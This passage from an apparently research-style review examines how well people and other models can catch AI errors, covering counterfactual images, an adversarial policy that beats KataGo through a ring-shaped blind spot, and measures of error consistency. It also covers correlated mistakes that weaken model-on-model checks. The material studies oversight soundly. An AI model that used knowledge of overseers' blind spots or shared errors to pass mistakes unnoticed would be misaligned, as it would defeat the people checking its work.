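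Alzahrani and colleagues broke the results down by how far each edit moved the count. Models gave the canonical number for 22 to 36 per cent of the pictures when the edit added parts, and for 64 to 67 per cent when it removed them. This gap is hard to explain if models were only miscounting by one and happening to land on the canonical number. It suggests that models fill in missing parts. People may also find a missing leg harder to notice than an extra one, so a test of oversight should include both kinds of edit.

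Counting ability still accounts for some of the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 per cent when the right answer was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more, so a wrong answer at the higher counts is weaker evidence that familiarity caused the mistake.

Majority votes among 25 annotators were right on 98.9 per cent of ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent of altered ones. The annotators had first passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. These figures don't measure a single overseer's accuracy, because voting hides a lot of individual error. If each annotator independently had only a 70 per cent chance of being right on each picture, a majority of 25 would still be right about 98 per cent of the time. The result does show that the pictures are readable. The two-second figure from Vo and colleagues is the better guide to individual accuracy, although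 it covers only animals.

Both teams then tried to weaken the error. The table gives the change in mean accuracy on counting questions about altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer only from what is visible | Vo and colleagues | +1.9 |
| Ask the model to double-check its answer | Vo and colleagues | +2.7 |
| Remove the background | Vo and colleagues | +21.1 |
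| Warn the model that some pictures are altered | Alzahrani and colleagues | +4.3 |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | Alzahrani and colleagues | +4.3 |
| Switch on reasoning (four open-weight models) | Alzahrani and colleagues | +3.8 |
| Increase the model's internal weighting of the relevant region (14 open-weight models) | Alzahrani and colleagues | +3.3 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Blurring and background removal both make the subject harder to recognise, so their gains fit the idea that recognition triggers the familiar answer. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general term ("this parrot" became "this animal") hardly changed accuracy, so the picture alone is enough to make the model recall the familiar answer.

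### How current is the failure?

Scores on the older benchmark have risen, but unevenly. Vo and colleagues later tested two more models, and GPT-5 scored 30.72 per cent while Grok-4 scored 17.71. In early 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance released a new family of models (ByteDance Seed, *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, 2026). The company reports benchmark scores of 77.4 per cent for Seed2.0 Pro, 62 for the older Seed1.8 and 28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. AnotherWrapper's *Vlmsarebiased leaderboard* lists the later Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6 per cent, but that page only collects scores from elsewhere.

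The newer models may have improved because they pick up more detail in the pictures, or because they trained on similar ones. Vo and colleagues published their images and code, so such training is possible. If it happened, a new kind of alteration might bring the error back.

Broader tests of visual weak spots also show progress. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21 to 31 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of three categories, and GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 in all three. Those tasks cover much more than counting, so the gains don't show that models are no longer biased towards familiar numbers.

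*CounterCount* is the best evidence that the failure persists, because its pictures are new and its models include some from the summer of 2026. It tested the two closed models only without reasoning, though people using them may well have it switched on. Reasoning added just 3.8 points for four open-weight models, but the effect could be larger in others. Results on one benchmark ranged from 28 to 77 per cent, so anyone planning a study of oversight should first test the chosen model on the chosen pictures.

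### Finding failing groups without a prior guess

The counterfactual studies began with a hunch about familiar numbers. An organisation that deploys a model may not have a hunch to start from, and would then have to look for features that the model's errors share.

One method is to cluster the failures. Researchers run the model on labelled images, mark each answer right or wrong, and use a second network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar images that the model often gets wrong, and someone tries to name what the images in each group share, such as "dogs in snow". To test such a method, researchers can plant failing groups and see how many it recovers. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this with 1,235 groups in *Domino*, and their method identified 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points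 more than earlier methods.

Clustering can only find failures in images that researchers already have. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) presented AdaVision, which let a person search billions of web images for failures. The user typed a description of a group, and the system retrieved matching images and ran the model on them. The user marked the wrong answers, and the next round retrieved more images like those failures. When a group was exhausted, a language model suggested new descriptions. The groups that users found had failure rates two to three times those of groups from automatic clustering. Further training on the examples also corrected the errors on images new to the model, which suggests that the errors had a shared cause.

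The models in these experiments are now old, but the procedure still raises a problem for oversight research. In AdaVision, a person had to recognise each failure before the search could follow it, so errors that people can't recognise would never enter the collection of failures. If researchers used that collection to test overseers, the overseers would look more capable than they are.

### Errors by programs that play better than people

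Unlike photographs, board games let researchers look for systematic mistakes in programs far stronger than any person, with the rules supplying the ground truth. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for blunders by KataGo, a free program that plays at a superhuman level. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo without playing good Go in the usual sense. It exploited one misjudgement by KataGo, which can treat a group of stones that forms a closed ring as safe even when the opponent is close to capturing it.

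The error meets the tests for being systematic. It recurred from game to game, and the attack also worked to some extent against other strong programs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes three attempts to remove it: training on such positions, repeating rounds of attack and defence, and changing the type of network. Newly trained attackers beat every version, and most of the reliable attacks still involved rings.

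People can see what the program misses, at least if they know about it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. He told the *Financial Times* that a person would easily spot the danger to the ring. But because Pelrine had studied the weakness beforehand, his games don't show whether an ordinary player would trust their own reading of the board while the program's display showed the program almost certain to win.

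Chess engines can misjudge a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw because the opponent has no way to break in, even with several extra pieces. An engine looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. In a fortress, every line ends with the extra pieces still on the board, so the engine may report a winning advantage even though neither side can make progress. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) reports that an engine's score tends to grow with deeper search when a position is really winning, but stays flat in a fortress. A flat score can therefore serve as a warning sign even when the correct evaluation is unknown, much like the consistency checks that other researchers run on engines.

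The error varies between programs. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained variants of the chess program AlphaZero to play in different ways. As a group, the variants solved twice as many hard puzzles as AlphaZero alone, including fortress-like positions named after the mathematician Roger Penrose.

An experienced player can often recognise a simple fortress in seconds by seeing that the pawns are locked and no piece can get through. The player has an advantage here because they can reason about the whole plan instead of move by move. But players also mistake positions for fortresses when a precise sequence of moves would break through, and then the engine is right. Endgame tablebases settle this for positions with up to seven pieces, because they store the exact results. In larger positions someone has to prove the draw, because a player's objection alone doesn't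 show that the engine is wrong.

### Does selection exaggerate the failure rate?

Researchers who look for failures will tend to find them, and some of those failures may be due to chance. Suppose a model errs at random on 5 per cent of all pictures, and evaluators run it on 1,000 and keep the 50 it got wrong as a hard test. The model's error rate on that test is 100 per cent because the pictures were chosen for its errors, but on a second run it will be about 5 per cent. If the model instead fails again on 45 of the 50, something about those pictures is causing the errors.

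Searching through many groups of pictures can also turn up an apparent systematic failure by chance. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of pictures of every kind, and researchers sort the pictures at random into 100 groups of 20. There is about a two in three chance that at least one group will contain six or more errors, an apparent failure rate of at least 30 per cent. Researchers who find a failing group therefore need to test the model on new pictures of the same kind, as Gao and colleagues did after retraining their models.

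The counterfactual studies largely avoid this form of the objection, because the errors recur when the tests are repeated and appear across many subjects. They are more open to the objection that their topics were chosen because models fail on them. Vo and colleagues say that failures they had observed informed the design of their benchmark. Alzahrani and colleagues describe checking image quality but do not mention selecting items that models got wrong, and they found an error rate of 50.5 per cent, compared with 82.95 per cent in the earlier study. The lower rate is consistent with the objection, but it could also come from newer models or from the four answer options, which let a guesser score 25 per cent.

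Even when a study doesn't select pictures that models got wrong, its average depends on which kinds of pictures it includes. Accuracy in *CounterCount* ranged from 20 per cent on insects and other crawling creatures to 82 per cent on housing. The canonical number made up 73 per cent of answers in the first category and 9 per cent in the second. Both studies also chose subjects with well-known counts, so neither average estimates how often models fail on unfamiliar pictures in general.

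Accuracy on altered pictures doesn't show how often such errors would occur in use. If only one picture in 100 were altered, mean accuracy in *CounterCount* would be about 91.2 per cent, compared with 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures alone. How researchers chose the pictures matters less for measuring whether people can correct the errors once they arise, provided that the choice didn't depend on how well people did on them.

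How common an error is affects how useful an overseer's objections look. Suppose a chess engine misjudges a fortress in one position out of 1,000. A player recognises 90 per cent of these errors and wrongly objects to 1 per cent of the other positions. In 100,000 positions, the player makes 90 justified objections and 999 mistaken ones, so about 8 per cent of the objections are right. In a test set where half the positions are misjudged fortresses, about 99 per cent of the same player's objections would be right.

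## Comparing where models and people go wrong

A chess player can correct an engine that misjudges fortresses only if the player judges those positions correctly, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether the player does. Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If they get the same 20 wrong, the person can't correct any of the model's errors, but if they have no errors in common, the person knows the right answer to all 20 pictures that the model gets wrong. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers have to compare their answers picture by picture to tell the cases apart.

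### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, the standard measure for this comparison. Researchers mark every answer from the two observers right or wrong, then calculate the observed agreement, o, which is the share of pictures that both get right plus the share that both get wrong.

Accurate observers will often agree by chance. Two observers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right on 81 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the expected agreement is

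e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they overlap less. The name is slightly misleading, because κ also counts shared successes. *Beyond accuracy* defends the name by arguing that accurate observers succeed together on most pictures, so their few errors are the most informative about how they differ.

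Researchers need the correct label for every picture to calculate κ. If a person and a model both answer "boat", only the label shows whether they are both right or both wrong.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove a result that makes κ easier to interpret. If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest, then κ equals the share copied. A κ of 0.4 therefore means that their results overlap as much as they would if one observer had copied 40 per cent of them from the other.

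### The share of the model's errors that a person could correct

Papers usually report κ and the two accuracies but not the unaided correction share, which is how often the person was right when the model was wrong. Readers can calculate it from the three reported figures.

Let p₁ be the person's accuracy, p₂ the model's, and b the share of pictures that both get right. The person alone is right on p₁ − b of the pictures, and the model alone on p₂ − b. Together these are all the pictures on which one is right and the other wrong, so

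p₁ + p₂ − 2b = 1 − o

Solving for b shows that the person alone is right on (1 − o + p₁ − p₂) / 2 of the pictures. Dividing this by the model's error rate, 1 − p₂, gives the unaided correction share:

s = (1 − o + p₁ − p₂) / [2(1 − p₂)]

Since o = e + κ(1 − e), the same share in terms of κ is

s = p₁ − κ(1 − e) / [2(1 − p₂)]

When the errors are unrelated, κ is 0 and the person is right as often on the pictures the model gets wrong as on the others. The formula reduces to s = p(1 − κ) when the person and the model have the same accuracy p.

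The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. A person and a model each classify 1,000 pictures and are each right on 800.

| Pictures | κ = 0 | κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 704 |
| Only the person right | 160 | 96 |
| Only the model right | 160 | 96 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 104 |
| Share of the model's 200 errors on which the person is right | 80% | 48% |

The copying model gives the same result. The person copies the mistake on 40 per cent of the AI model's errors and is right 80 per cent of the time on the rest, so the person is right on 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, of all the errors.

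The unaided share describes what a person knows before seeing the model's answer. A person who sees the answer may correct a larger or smaller share of the model's errors. A wrong answer might prompt a second look at a picture the person would otherwise have misread, or it might be so odd that the person works out what the model confused. Checking a proposed answer is also often easier than finding one. But the person may defer to the model, even after a correct first impression.

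It also leaves out the harm a person can do. If the person's answer replaced the model's on every picture, accuracy would stay at 80 per cent in both columns, because the person would introduce as many errors as they corrected. The person can improve on the model only by knowing which answers to change. If they always knew whose answer to believe, the pair would be right on 96 per cent of the pictures when κ is 0 and on 89.6 per cent when it is 0.4.

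### When the accuracies are far apart

Two observers can have a high κ only if their accuracies are similar. A model that is right much more often than a person must be right on many pictures that the person gets wrong, and each of those counts as a disagreement. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the observers is perfect.

LAION-C's Luminance Checkerboard images come close to that extreme. The best model is right on 98.6 per cent of them and the average person on 53.1 per cent, so κ can't exceed about 0.03. If κ is 0, the person would be right on 53 per cent of the model's errors, but if it is 0.03, on only about 3 per cent. A κ this close to zero would normally be read as "no relationship", but here the person could be right on almost any share of the model's errors, and that share is what matters for oversight. For very accurate models, researchers should count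 the images that only the person got right instead of working back from κ.

The problem is milder when the model nearly always fails. The models got so few of Vo and colleagues' altered animals right that, whatever κ is, people who had two seconds to look must know the answer to 94 to 96 per cent of the models' errors. For people who saw the picture for only 0.2 seconds, the range is 49 to 51 per cent. These ranges are approximate because the people and the models didn't answer exactly the same set of pictures.

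An evaluator who suspects a systematic error should measure people's accuracy on the pictures that trigger it, because a κ calculated over a large mixed collection will mostly reflect other errors.

### Which wrong answer do they give?

κ is the same whether two observers who both misclassify a bear call it a cat or one calls it a cat and the other a book. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam without looking at which wrong options the students chose. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may have misunderstood the same lesson, or the questions may be ambiguous.

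They therefore proposed misclassification agreement (MA), which uses only the pictures that both observers get wrong:

MA = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of those pictures on which both observers give the same wrong answer. The chance level, c, is calculated from how often each observer gives each answer on those pictures. If both spread their wrong answers evenly over 16 classes, c is 1/16, and an a of 0.5 gives an MA of about 0.47.

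When an overseer and a model are both wrong, the error shows up as a disagreement only if their wrong answers differ. In the illustration with κ = 0.4, the person and the model both got 104 pictures wrong. Suppose they gave the same wrong answer on 52 of these and different wrong answers on the other 52. The person's answer would then differ from the model's on 148 of the model's 200 errors (the 96 that the person got right plus the 52 with different wrong answers). On those 52, a person who compared the two answers could notice a problem and pass the picture to a specialist, even without knowing the right answer. On the 52 pictures where both gave the same wrong answer, the model's answer would appear to confirm the person's.

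MA works poorly for errors like the miscounted legs. If both observers answer "four" on every picture that they both get wrong, a and c are both 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. If "four" is very common but not universal, the formula still counts most of the agreement as chance. This correction for chance suits a comparison of how two systems confuse many classes, but it hides a wrong answer that both often give. For counterfactual images, reporting a itself is better.

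The same 2024 paper introduced a comparison by class, which Xu and colleagues use in their 2026 study under the name class-level error divergence (CLED). For each true class, such as "bear", researchers work out how each observer's errors are distributed over the wrong answers. They then compare the two distributions, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

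M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no wrong answer in common. If one observer calls 80 per cent of misread bears cats and 20 per cent dogs, while the other divides them equally, the divergence is about 0.07. CLED is the average over the true classes, weighted by the share of all errors that falls in each class:

CLED = Σ wᵢ × JSD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

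Researchers first add a small constant, usually one half, to every count so that a class with two or three errors doesn't produce an extreme value.

CLED can compare two observers even if they saw different pictures. It needs only a table of true classes against answers, so a researcher can compare a new model with people who took part in an experiment years ago. But it can't provide the unaided correction share, because a person and a model could confuse bears with cats equally often but on entirely different bears. The person would then classify correctly every picture the model got wrong.

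### How similar are people's and models' errors?

Li and colleagues report κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models on LAION-C, though elsewhere in the same paper they give the range as 0 to 0.4. If a person and a model were both 80 per cent accurate, the unaided person would be right on 68 per cent of the model's errors at a κ of 0.15, and on 44 per cent at 0.45. If Gemini 1.5 Pro's κ on Glitched images was within the same range, the average person would have been right on 49 to 64 per cent of its errors there. So people and models err on the same images more often than they would by chance, but people are still right on a large share of the images that models get wrong.

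LAION-C has only one human answer per image, so it can't show how consistent people are with each other. The modelvshuman set can, and Chang Ortega and colleagues report a κ of about 0.39 between people on its images. If two people with that κ were each 80 per cent accurate, one would be right on about 49 per cent of the other's errors. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large open model that had a κ of 0.28 with people. At the same accuracies, a person would be right on about 58 per cent of that model's errors, so by this measure people are a somewhat better check on the model than on each other.

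Wolff and colleagues also found that κ can change without retraining. Blurring the images before giving them to the model raised its κ with people to 0.37. Previous work had reported 0.31 for Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, and had suggested that learning to generate images made its errors more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. Shrinking the images in the same way for their own model raised its κ to 0.35.

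Their explanation is that participants saw each modelvshuman image for only 200 milliseconds, and in that time the human visual system picks up coarse patterns better than fine ones. The blurred images therefore gave the model roughly what the participants had. An overseer with a minute to look would also see the fine detail, so the higher κ may not apply to that person's errors. If it did, blurring would make the overseer less useful, because the model's mistakes would be more like the overseer's own. Blurring also changes the model's accuracy, and Wolff and colleagues point out that a model can reach the highest κ only by roughly matching human accuracy, including on images where it could do better.

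### How certain are these values?

Many earlier papers reported κ with no indication of its uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw N pictures at random from an experiment's N pictures, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. They do this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The intervals are wide. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. If a study found a κ of 0.4 for a person and a model who were both 80 per cent accurate, an interval from 0.3 to 0.5 would put the unaided correction share between 40 and 56 per cent. Small samples also tend to give values that are too low when accuracy is near perfect, because a resample may contain no errors by one of the observers, which makes κ 0.

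Klein and colleagues used the method to compare 52 models with people on modelvshuman. People were still more consistent with each other than models were with people, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. When they resampled the data 10,000 times, about 94 per cent of model pairs kept their original order on average (a Kendall's τ of 0.88). It is therefore fairly certain which models belong near the top and bottom of the list, but not how neighbouring models should be ordered. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to brains and behaviour, any of the ten leading models could have ranked second.

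The gap between people and machines is therefore probably real, though its size is less certain. People tend to have similar accuracies, while some models' accuracies were very different from people's in the same conditions. This alone makes the κ values between people higher, so it may account for part of the gap.

For new experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75 per cent, and no more than 90. An oversight study will often miss both targets, because few professionals will classify 1,000 images and a good model that rarely makes errors will have an accuracy well above 90 per cent. Such a study can still report the unaided correction share directly, with its own interval, if it collects enough of the model's errors.

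### Rankings that change with difficulty

Pooling easy and hard images can also produce agreement that has little to do with how two observers see. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 95 per cent of the easy images and 50 per cent of the hard ones, and each kind makes up half the set. Their errors are unrelated within each half, but κ over the whole set is about 0.25 because both make most of their errors on the hard images. The correction share is also lower, since the person is less likely to know the answer on a hard image. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the two rely on the same features.

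Xu and colleagues therefore compare 31 models with people separately in the near-OOD and far-OOD regimes, which group images by how hard people find them. For each kind of distortion, they average κ and MA between the model and people, then divide by the same average between people. A ratio of 1 means the model's errors resemble a person's as closely as another person's do.

The models belong to three families. Convolutional networks analyse an image by combining small neighbouring regions, vision transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly, and vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images with captions. On moderately difficult images, the vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than the vision transformers did. On very difficult images, the vision-language models and transformers were about equally human-like in their errors,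 and both were more so than the convolutional networks, whose κ with people fell almost to zero on heavily blurred and noisy images. At both levels of difficulty, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

These comparisons are between model families, and the significant ones had p-values below 0.01, so they are more reliable than a ranking of individual models. But models within a family share training methods and data, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture. More accurate families didn't always make more human-like errors. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images, but their errors on mildly distorted images were the least like people's.

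A κ from lightly distorted images is therefore a poor guide to heavily distorted ones. On the hardest images, a κ near zero means that people are right on the model's errors about as often as they are right on those images overall. By definition that isn't very often, so a κ near zero doesn't necessarily mean that people can catch the model's errors reliably.

People's error patterns help explain why κ and MA can diverge. On moderately difficult images, people often gave the same wrong answer, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these images contain "false leads" that point to one particular alternative. When contrast was heavily reduced, people largely agreed about which images they could read but gave different wrong answers to the rest. False leads are more dangerous for an overseer than low contrast, because the model may make the same mistake. A person who can't read a low-contrast image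 at least has reason to suspect that the model's answer is unreliable.

### Do more capable models share more mistakes?

An organisation may also have one model check another instead of relying on a person, but this will fail if both make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of such shared mistakes, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Unlike κ, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives to every option.

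The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For a question x with options i, that is Σ p₁(i) p₂(i), and averaging over all N questions gives

o = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵢ p₁(i) p₂(i)

For example, suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and one wrong answer 0.3, while a second model gives the right answer 0.6 and the same wrong answer 0.4. Their agreement on the question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If the second model's 0.4 were on a different wrong answer, their agreement would be 0.42.

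For the expected agreement, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. Goel and colleagues assume that unrelated models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has k options,

e = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (k − 1)

The last step is the same as for κ:

κₚ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

The expected part requires an answer key because q₁ and q₂ depend on which option is right, but the observed part does not. When only final answers are available, as with people, researchers can give the chosen option a probability of 1. In the illustration with κ = 0.4, κₚ would be about 0.30 if the questions had four options and the two observers gave the same wrong answer on half of their shared errors. κₚ also handles the miscounted legs better than MA does, since it is 1 when there are four options and both observers answer "four" to every five-legged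 animal.

Goel and colleagues calculated κₚ for 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that copies and closely related models wouldn't inflate the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

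*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often. Some pairs agreed surprisingly often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known link according to the paper, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Faulty answer keys may partly explain why more accurate models agree more. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up more of the remaining errors as models improve.

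Both papers date from 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in 2026 models. A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, shows that models still share mistakes. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

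Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after an adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41.

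If models share more of their mistakes as they improve, a second model becomes a weaker check, and catching errors depends more on people. But these studies compare models only with each other. A high κₚ between models could reflect errors that people also make or errors that any attentive person would catch.

### Errors that are easy to predict and hard to catch

Researchers often treat human-like errors as desirable. Xu and colleagues argue that a model which fails as people do is more predictable and easier to interpret, and that people will find its failures more acceptable. For example, if an organisation knows that its model miscounts legs as a hurried person does, it can send those pictures to a second reader. Errors are harder to prepare for when a model classifies objects by the strips of background between stickers, because people don't know from their own experience when that will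 fail.

But a person is also less likely to know the right answer when the model makes a human-like error. If a person and a model are both 80 per cent accurate, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the unaided correction share from 72 to 48 per cent. If they also tend to give the same wrong answer, the person will see fewer disagreements that might prompt a second look. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that human-like models can reproduce people's errors, biases and overconfident interpretations.

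The conflict is partly between the person who designs the check, who benefits from being able to predict the model's errors, and the person who carries it out, who benefits from not sharing them. Extra time can sometimes satisfy both. With the altered animals, people mostly made the model's mistake only when they had to hurry, so a designer can predict the error from people's quick judgments and then give overseers long enough to avoid it. More time won't help if the person and the model have learned the same falsehood. A lawyer who remembers a repealed rule as current law can study a model's answer for an hour and still agree with it, unless the procedure requires looking the rule up.

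## Comparing models when nobody has the correct answers

Error consistency and the unaided correction share both require a correct label for every picture, but organisations often use models on inputs with no known correct label. Evaluators can then compare only the models' behaviour, for example how closely their answers match people's or how often a model's answers contradict each other. Which comparison is useful depends on why the correct answer is missing.

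### Why the answer may be missing

Some inputs are ambiguous, meaning they support more than one answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people say a blurred photograph shows a dog and 40 per cent say a cat. The photographer may know which animal it was, but the picture alone isn't clear enough to tell.

Other inputs are so badly damaged that people can't recognise them. At the strongest level of LAION-C's Stickers distortion, the patches hide 92 per cent of the object. Researchers who add the damage themselves still have the original label, but an insurer who receives a ruined photograph does not. People tend to split between a few plausible answers when a picture is ambiguous, but they guess or decline to answer when they can't recognise it.

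People can also read some inputs without being able to check the answers. A beginner can see where every chess piece is without knowing who is winning, and anyone can understand a question about the US Senate in 2035 without being able to answer it.

The spread of human answers is a reasonable standard for an ambiguous photograph, because it reflects how much the picture reveals. If the photograph is unrecognisable, that standard is mostly "I can't tell". But people's answers about a difficult chess position would mainly reflect how well they play chess, so evaluators need a standard that doesn't rely on human answers.

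### The spread of human answers

Suppose one model is certain that the blurred photograph shows a dog, while another gives "dog" a probability of 60 per cent and "cat" 40 per cent. If evaluators use the majority answer as the label and look only at each model's most probable answer, both models are right. The total variation distance compares the full distributions instead:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives it. For the certain model, D = ½ (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. For the 60/40 model, D = 0.

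*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) proves a general version of this result for language models that imitate survey respondents. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one matches the distribution of human answers exactly and the other is at a distance of 1 − p from it, where p is the share of people who give the most common answer. With ten equally popular answers, that distance would be 0.9.

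Scoring against one person's answer can even rank the worse model first. If the person says "cat", which has a 40 per cent chance of happening, the 60/40 model would be marked wrong and a model certain of "cat" would be marked right, although the certain model is 0.6 away from the human distribution.

Evaluators therefore need many answers to each picture. If only ten people answered, a model that matched the true 60/40 split would still differ from their answers by about 0.12 on average, because small samples vary.

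*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is a test with 900 images and ten answer classes, all familiar mammals such as tigers, zebras and bears. In 300 images, one of these mammals is clearly visible. For another 400, the correct response is to abstain because they show something else, such as a truck, a donkey, a drawing of an elephant or a zebra with an elephant's head. The remaining 200 are photographs cropped or damaged to varying degrees, and online workers classified only these, giving 134 answers per picture.

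The workers could choose one of ten mammals or a single option that covered "none of the ten", "uncertain" and "unrecognisable". This option includes abstentions in the distribution of human answers, but it doesn't distinguish someone who sees a truck from someone who can't make out anything. Lee and colleagues chose the number of workers per picture to keep the error within 5 per cent. But for a 60/40 split, the usual 95 per cent margin of error with 134 people is about eight percentage points, so small differences between models on a single picture mean little.

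They measure the difference between people and models with the Hellinger distance, whose standard form is

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

In the dog example, this gives about 0.47 for the certain model and 0 for the 60/40 model. Lee and colleagues prefer this distance to total variation because they argue that it takes every answer into account. In their example, everyone gives the same answer, and two models each give that answer a probability of 0.3 but spread the rest differently. But the standard formula gives both models 0.67. When people are unanimous, neither distance shows whether a model spreads its probability over two animals or four.

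The study tested five kinds of image classifier, each with several methods for deciding when to abstain. When the classifiers learned only from the study's training photographs, their distances from people on the damaged images ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. Prior training on ImageNet reduced the best distance to 0.26. Part of that improvement may come from familiarity, because the damaged images were made from photographs in a larger version of ImageNet. The method of abstaining mattered more than the kind of classifier, so the results rank combinations of the two. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the distances are weak evidence about current systems.

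A 60/40 split can also arise in different ways. Sixty people may be sure they see a dog and 40 sure they see a cat, or all 100 may be torn. Wang and colleagues addressed this in survey research by asking each of 193 people to divide probability among the possible answers to 100 questions. The same method would work with pictures and show whether a second opinion is likely to help an unsure overseer.

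### When should a model match people?

Sometimes human answers define what is correct. If people disagree about whether a shade is blue or green, a model that matches the proportion of people who give each answer has described the shade as well as anyone can. But whether a blurred photograph shows a dog or a cat doesn't depend on people's answers.

If 60 per cent of people say "dog" and 40 per cent say "cat" for each of 100 such photographs, the set could contain 60 dogs and 40 cats, or 100 dogs. In the first case, the 60/40 model is well calibrated, and its uncertainty gives an overseer a reason to look for other evidence. In the second, the blur has misled 40 per cent of people, and the model has reproduced their mistake. The human answers are the same in both cases, so an overseer can't use them to tell the two apart.

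The pictures of animals with an extra leg show how much the choice of human standard matters. When Vo and colleagues showed people these pictures for 0.2 seconds, half of the answers were right and about a third gave the animal's usual number of legs. A model that always counted correctly would be at a distance of 0.5 from those answers, while a model that reproduced them would be at a distance of 0. Compared with people who had two seconds, the correct model's distance would be only about 0.06. Evaluators who want a standard for careful oversight should therefore give people enough time, and should use similar pictures with known labels to check that people's doubts are justified.

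Lee and colleagues treat abstention as the best response to images that most people can't recognise. On these images, their reliability score gives a model one point for abstaining, zero for naming the animal correctly, and a penalty for naming the wrong one. This makes some sense if a person has to confirm every answer, because nobody could confirm a correct one here. But a model that recognises these animals better than people do scores lower than one that abstains. Evaluators need the original label to apply the rule, since otherwise they can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

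The size of the penalty for errors can change which model ranks first. With no penalty, a model that abstained when its probabilities were spread out scored 737 of a possible 900 points, and one that abstained when an image was unlike its training images scored 639. With a penalty of 450 points per error, they scored −44,263 and −29,061. These scores imply that the first model made 100 errors and the second made 66, so their order reverses once the penalty for an error is about three times the reward for a correct response.

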